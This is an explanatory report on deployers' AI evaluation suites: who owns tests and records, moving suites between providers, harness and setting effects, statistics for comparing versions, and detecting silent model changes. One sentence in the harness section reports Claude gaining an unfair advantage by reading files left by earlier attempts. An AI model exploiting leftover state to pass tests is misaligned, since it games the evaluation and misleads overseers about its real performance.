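# Portable evaluation suites and the independent oversight of deployed AI: who should hold the tests and the records

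## What is an evaluation suite, and who holds it today?

An evaluation suite is a set of tests for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, together with the rules for marking the system's outputs and the settings for running the tests. Organisations mainly use a suite to repeat the same tests after every change to a system and compare the results with earlier ones. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, especially need such tests because their outputs vary from run to run and reading the code does not reveal how they will behave.

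Most organisations that use AI rent it. A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital, a bank, an insurer or a public agency. The EU's AI Act has close legal equivalents for both terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority" for more than personal purposes. Often there are two companies on the provider's side, a model provider that trains the model and a system vendor that builds a product around it. Under the Act, a deployer that builds its own system around a rented model can also count as that system's provider.

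Suppose a health insurer rents a language model to sort customers' appeals against refused claims. For each appeal, the system reads the customer's letter, the policy and the medical notes. It recommends paying the claim, upholding the refusal or sending the file to a doctor, and drafts a reply. An employee confirms the recommendation before the reply goes out. To test the system, the insurer has 400 past appeals with agreed correct outcomes.

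Real insurers are close to this. In a survey by 16 US states, published by the insurance regulators' association NAIC (2025), 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, though the figure covers every kind of use. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told fathomai about a very similar case: an AI agent that rules on customers' challenges to insurance decisions. Chowdhury said no ready-made benchmark exists for such an agent.

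### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

The model is one component of the system that handles an appeal. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other usual components: an input filter, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a store of documents that the system searches for information, and an output filter. The insurer's system would include instructions on how to read a policy, the policy documents, and the employee who confirms each recommendation.

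Providers usually publish benchmark scores for the model alone. Benchmarks are standard test sets for comparing models. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, explain why such scores do not show how a particular deployment behaves. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the trained model, S is everything around it (instructions, memory, document retrieval, tools and interface), and C is the context (the users, the task and the human oversight). A test of M alone determines B only if S and C are constant or make no difference, and neither condition usually holds in real deployments.

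Two clinical systems can run the same model yet behave differently in ways that no score for the model could capture. For example, one system passes a user's question straight to the model and returns the first answer, while the other has to collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked. The second points out the missing information and makes no recommendation until the user supplies it.

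Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 180 transcripts from three models in four set-ups. Two coders, who did not know which set-up had produced each transcript, scored from 0 to 2 how far each response helped the user to check it. In one set-up, the model was explicitly instructed to support such checking. The instructions raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much older model, averaged 0.33 in every set-up. With about fifteen transcripts for each model in each set-up, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the models is hard to dismiss. For the insurer, this means that instructions that make one model behave well may do nothing for its replacement.

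Defenders of benchmarks can reply that, because every deployment is different, only benchmarks scale and allow comparison across companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept part of this, and call such benchmarks a useful and often necessary proxy for what a model can do. That seems right. A benchmark can help the insurer decide which models to try, but it cannot measure the share of valid appeals that the finished system will wrongly reject.

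The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that failures can begin outside the model, in data collection or in how the system's parts fit together.

Professional testing firms already work on this basis. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), testers used standard benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, for general risks such as offensive content. They needed purpose-made items to test whether an application answered correctly from a company's own documents, and 13 of the 17 participants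 had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. Four hundred appeals with agreed outcomes are therefore scarce and valuable. IMDA's guide also rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark.

### The parts of a suite

A test item is a case with an input and either a correct answer or a rule for judging the output. One past appeal, with its documents and agreed outcome, is one item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the model provider Anthropic, sets the demanding standard that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on an item. An appeal on which the insurer's reviewers still disagree would not meet this standard.

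Four hundred appeals is a reasonable size for a test set. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred. If the system sorts 90% of appeals correctly, a random sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. But it can easily miss rare faults. An error that affects one appeal in a thousand has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in the sample.

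A grader decides whether an output passes. For the sorting, a few lines of code can compare the recommended outcome with the agreed one. A person or an LLM judge, a second model that applies written marking criteria, has the harder task of deciding whether the draft reply explains the decision fairly. Faulty graders can distort a score badly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic then noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%.

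The harness is the software that sends test items to the system, gives it tools and instructions, and collects its outputs. It also has to start every case from a clean state. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading files that earlier attempts had left behind.

Settings are the choices that affect a run, such as the model version, how random its outputs are, how much reasoning it may do and how many attempts it gets at each item. The number of attempts matters because a system that gets an appeal right in 75% of attempts will get it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a single attempt can make an inconsistent system look reliable. The company that serves the model is also a setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, warns in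 *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different companies may run the same model with materially different capabilities.

Evaluation records are the data kept from a run. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, the LLM judge's own logs, the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Without these, the logs may be impossible to interpret later. The insurer needs item-level results, meaning the output and score for each item, because an overall score of 91% doesn't show which appeals the system got wrong.

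| Part | Who usually makes it | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The deployer's own experts, often with a testing firm | The deployer's files, with a copy on the testing platform |
| Graders | Engineers at the deployer or testing firm; an LLM judge often runs on a rented model | The testing platform or a code repository |
| Harness | A tool vendor, a testing firm or an open-source project | The vendor's or tester's servers, or the deployer's own if it hosts the tool |
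| Settings | Whoever runs the test; the provider controls some serving details | The testing platform, with serving details at the provider |
| Evaluation records | The harness, automatically | The platform that ran the test |
| Production logs | The live system, automatically | The deployer's systems, a monitoring vendor's platform, or the provider's servers |

The evidence for the right-hand column is thin. In the Singapore pilot, ten of the testers ran the tests on their own proprietary platforms, which presumably left the first copy of the records there. But the pilot was short and installing a platform inside a deployer's network takes time, so they may have done this more for convenience than because it was settled practice. In at least two cases the tester worked inside the deployer's staging environment instead. The tools on the market also allow either arrangement, so where a suite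 sits is largely a matter of choice and contract. Anthropic's engineers mention Langfuse, which a company can host itself if its data must stay in a particular place, alongside commercial platforms such as Braintrust, and they note that many teams write their own scripts.

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) treats a test set as infrastructure because people write it once and can rerun it for every new model or change to the system. But Anthropic's engineers found that a suite needs continuing maintenance and a clear owner. At Anthropic, a dedicated team owns the core infrastructure, while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the items and run the tests.

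### Production logs

A production log records what the system did in real use. It looks much like an evaluation record but normally lacks the correct answer. The insurer's log shows that the system recommended upholding a refusal on a certain day, but someone has to review the case to find out whether that was right. Logs also contain situations that nobody thought to test, and a careful deployer turns the failures it finds there into new test items.

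*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, sets out three questions for any measurement: what claim it supports, under which conditions, and with what assumptions. Judged by these questions, a log can support a claim about how often employees overruled the system last month, but not, by itself, a claim that a new model version is better than the old one, because the two versions will have handled different appeals.

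Logs appear to be more common than tests. LangChain, which sells tools for both, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 94% of respondents with agents in live use had some way of observing them, while 52.4% of organisations ran tests on prepared test sets. The two percentages cover different groups, and the respondents may well come disproportionately from companies that already buy such tools. Not all logs are detailed enough to be useful. In four of the Singapore cases, testers could not trace what happened inside the application.

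### What "belonging to the deployer" could mean

The proposal is that a deployer's evaluation suite and records should belong to the deployer, rather than to the provider or the vendor of the testing tool. The insurer would own the 400 appeals, the graders, the settings and the results of every run, but not the provider's own test sets. The proposal also assumes portability, meaning that the deployer can run the same suite on another provider's system and read old records without the platform that made them.

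Leaving aside who has legal title, "belonging" can mean five things, and a contract can grant some of them without the others.

- Possession: the insurer has a complete, readable copy of the suite and the records on machines it controls. A login to a vendor's dashboard falls short of this, since it may end with the subscription.
- The right to run the tests. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a law school whose draft licence for a new AI platform prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The parties removed the restriction in last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suspect that it may have been standard wording. Under such a clause the insurer could possess all 400 appeals and have no lawful way to use them.
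- The right to show results to others, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or a customer whose appeal failed. An insurer may be free to test a system and still owe the provider confidentiality about the scores.
- The right to keep others out. The insurer has good reason to keep its items from the provider, because test items that enter a model's training data raise its score without raising its ability, a problem known as contamination. The appeals also contain medical information. But the same right would let the insurer turn away an auditor.
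- The right to move or delete the suite and the records. Moving them lets the insurer change provider or platform without losing its history. Deletion protects customers' medical data, and it would also allow an insurer to destroy the test results that showed it knew about a fault.

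## How is a test suite moved from one provider to another, and what breaks?

A deployer moves its test suite either because it wants another company's model or because the platform that runs its tests closes or no longer suits it. The test items usually transfer almost intact, but the deployer has to rebuild the graders, the harness and the settings, and any one of these can shift the score by itself. If the insurer's system scored 92% before a move and 89% after it, the cause may be the new model, the new testing tool or chance.

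The best protection is to change one thing at a time. An insurer that wants to leave both its model provider and its testing platform should first rebuild the suite on the new platform and run it there against the old model. Because the model has not changed, any difference from the old records comes from the change of platform or from random variation. The insurer should switch models only after this comparison. The comparison works only while the provider still offers the old model and the insurer can still read its old results, and other companies often decide when each of these ends.

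### The closure of OpenAI's Evals platform

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a hosted service called Evals. Customers used it to store test items and graders, run their tests and read the results on a dashboard or through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), which announced a set of tools for building agents, listed manual evaluation pipelines among past nuisances. Eight months later, on 3 June 2026, the company added a note to the same page saying that Evals would be unavailable from 30 November.

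According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. Customers therefore had 150 days to run tests on the platform and another 30 to copy what was there. OpenAI also scheduled its reusable prompts, instructions that customers store on its servers and call by reference, to shut down on 30 November. An insurer that kept its system prompt and its tests with OpenAI had to copy both or lose the description of its system as well as the evidence about it.

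OpenAI recommended Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool it has bought, as a replacement. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells customers to recreate each evaluation by hand, copying the prompts, model choice, test cases and marking rules into a configuration file. OpenAI warns that scores based on text similarity may differ between the two systems. It also tells customers to validate any rebuilt grader, especially LLM judges, before relying on it to decide whether a new version is worse.

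It is less clear what customers could export. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, the user cboisen reported that the guide mentioned a button for exporting a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration, but that the live product had no such button. The existing export option produced a JSONL file (plain text with one record per line). Another poster, who signed as Mark G. and may or may not work for OpenAI, replied that such a file holds the results of a completed run but too little else to rebuild the test. The guide now explains only how to recreate the test manually and notes that this needs no export feature, which suggests that OpenAI changed the guide instead of adding the button.

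The API offered a better way to export results, since a customer could fetch them one item at a time, as OpenAI's *Output Items* reference shows. Each record included the input item, the graders' results and a sample from the model, according to RubyDoc.info's *Class* listing for OpenAI's software library. A deployer with an available programmer could have saved its whole item-level history this way. The run summaries alone held far less. OpenAI's example summary counts the items that passed, failed and errored but doesn't identify them.

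Runs completed on Evals did not move to Promptfoo. OpenAI's notices mention neither an archive of old runs nor a date for deleting them. With the dashboard and the API gone, a customer would have no ordinary way to read a run it had not copied.

The first stage of the closure went to plan. By 18 November OpenAI listed the service as read-only, with 30 November still its last day. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published by TechRepublic on 1 December, described the shutdown as scheduled for 30 November. It very probably went ahead, but this is an inference from the timetable, not a firsthand report.

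Gonzales also warns that customers who missed the notice could more easily overlook a test that never ran than one that failed, if their release software still reports a pass. The insurer can guard against this by making its release process stop whenever fewer than 400 results come back.

Six months is reasonable notice. Promptfoo also keeps the suite in a file beside the customer's own code, so customers who finished the move became less dependent on OpenAI's servers. The closure mainly hurt customers who had used the dashboard as their archive.

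### Exporting the items and rebuilding the graders

Customers could upload test items to OpenAI's Evals platform as a JSONL file. In OpenAI's example, each line contains an IT support ticket and the category a person gave it. Almost any other tool can read such a file, or a programmer can convert it in a few lines of code, and shared formats reduce even that work. The links between the items and the rest of the evaluation are more likely to break in a move. An evaluation on the platform refers to its data by an identifier that works only there, and its prompts contain placeholders that the platform fills in from each item.

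The insurer's larger risk is losing the documents behind each appeal. An agreed outcome is correct only under the policy wording that applied at the time. If the old policies are in a search store on the provider's servers and the insurer exports only the customers' letters, some of the agreed outcomes will become wrong without any error message. The insurer can catch missing or damaged data by counting the exported items and comparing a checksum of each file. To catch missing context, an employee can decide twenty or so appeals using only the exported files. If the employee cannot reach the agreed outcome for an appeal, the insurer should check whether the export omitted something.

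Graders written as code are easy to rebuild, though small differences in how two tools treat capital letters or stray spaces can turn passes into failures. Similarity graders, which score how close a draft reply is to a model answer, are harder to rebuild because a pass mark of 0.8 may be stricter or looser on one tool than on another. The insurer can check any kind of rebuilt grader by using it to mark the stored outputs from an old run again and comparing the verdicts. The outputs are identical, so any disagreement comes from the grader. The insurer can't run this check if it kept the scores but not the outputs.

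An LLM judge can disappear even if the insurer doesn't move its test suite. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews. But its list shows GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o shutting down on 14 January 2027, three months after a notice dated 14 October 2026. Judges that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own examples) follow the base model's retirement schedule. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5, from GPT-5.6 Sol in an earlier copy of the list to GPT-6.1 Sol by November.

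Before retiring the old judge, the insurer should have both judges mark the same set of stored replies, including some that its own staff have marked. If the old judge passes 85 of 100 replies and the new one passes 78, a seven-point fall in the score after the switch would be due to the change of judge rather than the system under test.

Raw agreement between a judge and the staff can also mislead. If each passes 85% of replies, they would agree on 74.5% of them by chance (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 90% raw agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Because this is much less impressive than 90%, the insurer would want to read the ten disputed replies before trusting the new judge.

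Some tests have no counterpart on the new tool. In its guide to moving suites from Promptfoo, Langfuse advises customers to leave their red teaming (simulated attacks on a system) on Promptfoo, because Langfuse has no equivalent. It also suggests that customers move gradually and run both tools side by side, which is a convenient way to do the bridging run.

### Adapting the harness

Providers' interfaces differ in how they take in standing instructions, describe the tools a model may use and return a tool's results. For example, one interface takes the instructions as the first message of the conversation, while another takes them in a separate field. OpenAI's Evals API could test other companies' models, but only those that accepted OpenAI's Chat Completions API format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*.

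A mistake in translating the suite usually looks like a bad answer from the model. If the new harness drops the medical notes from the message, the model will recommend the wrong outcome and the grader will fail it. Before a full run, the insurer should send a few appeals through, read the complete text that reaches the model and confirm that every tool call returns what it should. It should also count errors separately from wrong answers, as OpenAI's summaries did, because an appeal that gets no reply lowers the score as much as a bad decision but reflects a technical fault.

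A harness can work without faults and still change a score enormously. The best current example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which an AI agent has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

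ARC Prize's *Results* table gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 100% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model needed the Provider Adapter to reach that score. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The harness may even determine which company's model scores higher. The same table gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72%, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that it scored 79% on the Standard harness. If the higher score comes from an adapter, as the gap suggests, then OpenAI's model leads by about two points on one kind of harness and Anthropic's by almost nine on the other.

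ARC Prize published fuller figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with the cost of each run (here to the nearest thousand dollars).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

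TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harness settings in the summer. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score about tripled when the company retained the reasoning and condensed old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses. Even so, many outlets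 compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the official harness as if the two models had taken the same test. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done so.

OpenAI clearly benefits from the more generous set-up, but both sides have a reasonable case because the two harnesses measure different things. A common harness measures how models compare under the same conditions, while a harness built for one provider's features measures what a customer can get from that provider. The insurer should give most weight to the harness it will use in real work, since those results will affect its customers. It should still run a plain common version on both models to find out, before it signs, whether the new model does well only with features that no other provider offers. If so, the next move will be harder.

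The insurer's gap will probably be smaller than 30 points. ARC-AGI-3 games take many moves, and an agent that loses its reasoning after each one is at a severe disadvantage. An appeal takes only one or a few calls to the model, so there is much less reasoning to lose. The effect will probably be larger for agents that work on a file for hours.

### Matching the settings

Settings with the same name are not equivalent across providers. Each provider defines its own "high" reasoning effort, and nobody has calibrated one company's "high" against another's. Even with a single model, a higher setting can cost less. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost almost twice as much at medium effort as at maximum, because it took more moves to finish each game at medium.

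The insurer will do better to match the results it cares about, such as cost per appeal or the time a customer waits, and to record the setting that achieved the match. Some settings have no equivalent at the new provider. If the new provider offers no control over randomness, for example, the insurer can run each appeal several times on both models and compare how often each model's answers vary.

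### Comparing the new results with the old

Suppose the insurer has finished its bridging run and found no difference between the tools. It now runs its 400 appeals on a new model version. The old version passed 368 (92%), and the new one passes 356 (89%). The insurer wants to know whether the new version is really worse.

If the insurer has only the two totals, it has to treat them as results from two unrelated samples. The pooled pass rate is 724 out of 800, or 0.905, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.905 × 0.095 × 2/400), about 0.0207. Dividing the observed difference of 0.03 by this gives z ≈ 1.45 and a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The decline is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

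But the samples are not unrelated, since both versions decided the same appeals. If the insurer kept item-level results, it can line them up.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 348 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 24 |

The versions got the same result on 372 appeals, so only the other 28 can help show which is better. Of these, 20 newly fail and 8 newly pass. If the versions were equally good, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 under that assumption. The chance is about 3.6% (p ≈ 0.036), so the run that looked inconclusive now counts as evidence that the new version is worse.

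The totals cannot replace the missing detail, because scores of 368 and 356 would also fit 12 new failures and no new passes (p ≈ 0.0005), or 44 new failures and 32 new passes (p ≈ 0.2). An insurer that saved only its scores cannot tell whether its evidence is strong or weak.

A p-value of 0.036 is not proof either. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, so the true change could be trivial or serious. The result also depends on correct grading. If the grader had wrongly failed five of the 20 new failures, the split would be 15 to 8 and the p-value would rise to 0.21. Reading the 28 files would take the insurer's staff perhaps a day and is the most useful next step. It would also show whether the new version wrongly refuses valid claims or merely sends too many files to a doctor, which matters more than the number of failures.

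A small test suite can miss a real decline. If results change on about 7% of items, as they did here, the insurer would need roughly 600 appeals to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point decline by comparing results item by item. If it compared only totals, it would need about 1,500 appeals for each version. Keeping item-level results therefore costs almost nothing and helps more than doubling the size of the suite.

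A test with no failures doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. Suppose neither version revealed one customer's medical details to another in 400 appeals. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after zero failures in n tries. An insurer with 100,000 appeals a year could have about 750 leaks a year and still have a 5% chance of passing this test. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a leak.

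### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on the statistics of such tests. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on one fixed set of items, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar items that could have been in the set.

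An insurer mostly wants generalised accuracy, because it will never see those 400 appeals again. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain than benchmark accuracy because the estimate also depends on which appeals happened to be chosen. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For example, the new version might be reliably worse on the insurer's 400 appeals but no worse on next year's. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

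Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. The simplest such model treats the log-odds of a pass as the system's ability minus the item's difficulty, and estimates both from the item-level results. The NIST team tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). Its accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower margins of error.

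The models also show where failures come from, which affects the remedy. A set of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin questions, their results varied less when the same question was repeated and more from one question to another. If the insurer's system always fails the same 40 appeals, the insurer could send those appeals to a doctor. It could instead run each appeal three times and take the majority answer if the system fails every appeal a tenth of the time.

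The same split helps an insurer decide whether to run each appeal more times or collect more appeals. With n appeals and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is (σ²_between + σ²_within/k)/n, where σ²_between is the variance between appeals and σ²_within is the variance between runs of the same appeal. Suppose these are 0.06 and 0.03. With 400 appeals, going from one run to five reduces the standard error only from 1.5 points to about 1.3, at five times the cost. Adding appeals would reduce it more, if the insurer can find them.

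Difficulty estimates can also expose bad items. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or some of the labels may be wrong.

Most deployers will get less from this method than NIST did. It relies on more assumptions than a simple average, and NIST's 22 models provide far more information about each item than two versions of one system. For a single comparison of two versions, McNemar's test is simpler and hard to misuse. The NIST approach becomes worthwhile once a deployer has kept years of item-level results from many versions.

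### Detecting an unannounced change in a hosted model

A model can also change while the insurer stays with the same provider, because some model names are pointers that the provider can redirect to a newer version. OpenAI's "gpt-4-turbo-preview", for example, pointed to a particular dated version. The first precaution is to request a dated version and store the model name returned with each response, so that any mismatch can be noticed. An example run summary in OpenAI's documentation lists GPT-4.1 as the model for the run, but a 2024 version of GPT-4o as the model that did the work. This is presumably an error in the documentation, but the same mismatch in a live record would be a reason to contact the provider.

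Two models with the same name may behave differently, because the company that serves a model can reduce its numerical precision to save money, or alter the software around it, without changing the name. Rerunning the 400 appeals will reveal a large change but will often miss a small one. If a change moved 2% of the appeals from pass to fail and 1% from fail to pass, McNemar's test would fail to detect it more than three times in four.

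Tests that compare the wording of outputs are more sensitive than tests that count passes, because a model's phrasing can shift long before its decisions do. On the day it approves the system, the insurer sends a fixed set of prompts several times each and saves the replies. Later it sends the same prompts again and checks whether the new replies differ from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. Exact matching would raise constant false alarms, since replies to the same prompt vary even when the system hasn't changed.

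Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare old and new replies using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Given a function that scores how similar two replies are, the squared discrepancy is the average similarity among old replies, plus the average among new replies, minus twice the average between old and new. Apart from sampling error, it is zero when both sets come from the same distribution. To test whether an observed value is too large to be chance, an evaluator can shuffle the old and new labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

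With an average of ten samples per prompt, their best simple test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against a range of alterations. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) that offered Meta's openly published Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed detectably from those of Meta's own release, which shows that serving altered models was not rare. The finding is over two years old and concerns open models that many companies serve, so it is weak evidence of how often a large provider alters its own model today.

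A much cheaper test is possible when an API returns the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token (a word or part of one). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) request a single token and track the average probabilities over time. They detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many APIs do not return these probabilities, so testers can only compare the texts they produce.

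A deployer that runs such a test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm. The median power is 77.4%, but the test is likely to miss some subtle changes, and it is just as likely to miss them again the next week. Cost-cutting is a likelier cause of silent changes than deceit, but a provider that wanted to conceal a change could recognise the repeated prompts and send them to the old model. Mixing the prompts into normal traffic makes them harder to recognise.

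An alarm means only that the outputs have changed, and they may have improved. The insurer then runs the full 400 appeals, compares the results item by item with the last approved run, and asks the provider what it changed.

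## Which common formats and standards exist for tests and results?

Much of the work of moving a suite comes from tools storing the same information in different ways, and common standards could remove some of that work. A test format specifies how to record items, graders and settings so that another tool can run them. A result format specifies how to record what happened in a run. A testing procedure covers how to test well, such as how to choose items, how to check a grader and what to report.

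Portability needs open formats for tests and results but not a common procedure, since the insurer can move a badly designed test as easily as a good one. An auditor who can read the insurer's records still has to judge whether the test was any good, though, and an agreed procedure would help.

A format can be open without being widely used. The insurer could manage with any documented text format, because its own programmer could convert the files, but an auditor with thirty clients would benefit much more if all the clients used the same format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs and nobody has enough incentive to build alone. Deployers, for example, lack enough incentive because most of the benefit of a common format would go to the people who check them.

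### Inspect and other ways to write a test

Inspect is the closest thing to a shared test format. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, released this open-source framework in 2024. An Inspect task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each item in the dataset has an input and a target answer. The solver is the series of steps that turns an input into an output. It may be a single model call or a long session in which an agent uses tools. The scorer compares the output with the target, using code or an LLM judge.

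For the insurer, the dataset would be the 400 appeals with their agreed outcomes. The solver would gather the letter, the policy and the medical notes, add the system prompt and call the model. One scorer would check the recommended outcome and another would judge the draft reply. To try a different model, the insurer would change the model's name and keep the same dataset and scorers. The solver could instead call the insurer's own application rather than rebuild its steps. This is usually better, because a rebuilt copy tends to drift from the system that handles real appeals.

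The dataset is plain data, but solvers and scorers are Python programs written for Inspect, so moving to another tool still means rewriting them. But Inspect is open source, so the insurer can store a working copy with its suite and doesn't depend on a vendor staying in business. Inspect's logs are also unusually complete. According to Batzner and colleagues, they record the dataset, the model, software versions, generation settings, the solver's steps, the scorers' totals and a trace of every item.

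The main research alternatives are lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and HELM, from Stanford University. Researchers use both mostly to run public benchmarks on many models. The item-level log is optional in lm-evaluation-harness, so an insurer that left it off would keep only the totals. Promptfoo's configuration files suit teams with fewer programmers. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, comes with many public benchmarks installed. For agents, newer projects such as CUBE and Harbor try to standardise descriptions of a test's tasks, tools and computing environment.

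### The Every Eval Ever schema, field by field

Every Eval Ever is a format for recording test results, launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a research project across many institutions. Tools such as Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness run the tests, and converters turn their logs into one file per run, with an optional second file for the individual items. The coalition's guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to publish a record on a model's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

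The invented record below describes the insurer's run of its new model version, which passed 356 of 400 appeals.

| Field | What it holds | The insurer's entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Version of the format | 0.2.2 | Yes |
| `evaluation_id` | Unique name for the run | appeals-400/modelmaker/model-b/1796083200 | Yes |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran | 30 November 2026 | No |
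| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record | 1796083200 (1 December 2026, in computer time) | Yes |
| `source_metadata` | Who produced the result, and their relation to the model's developer | The insurer, from its own run | Yes |
| `eval_library` | Harness and its version | Inspect, with version number | Yes |
| `model_info` | Model, and the platform or software that served it | modelmaker/model-b, through the maker's API | Yes |
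| `evaluation_results` | One entry for each metric | Correct outcome: 0.89 | Yes |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Pointer to the item-level file, with a checksum and row count | 400 rows | No |

Each entry under `evaluation_results` must give the test's name, the source of its data, the meaning of the metric and the score. The insurer would mark its data source as "other", the option for private datasets. It would record that scores range from 0 to 1, that higher is better, and that the score of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.016. A second entry could hold the LLM judge's score for the draft replies, along with the judge's name and instructions. Generation settings, such as output randomness and maximum reply length, are optional.

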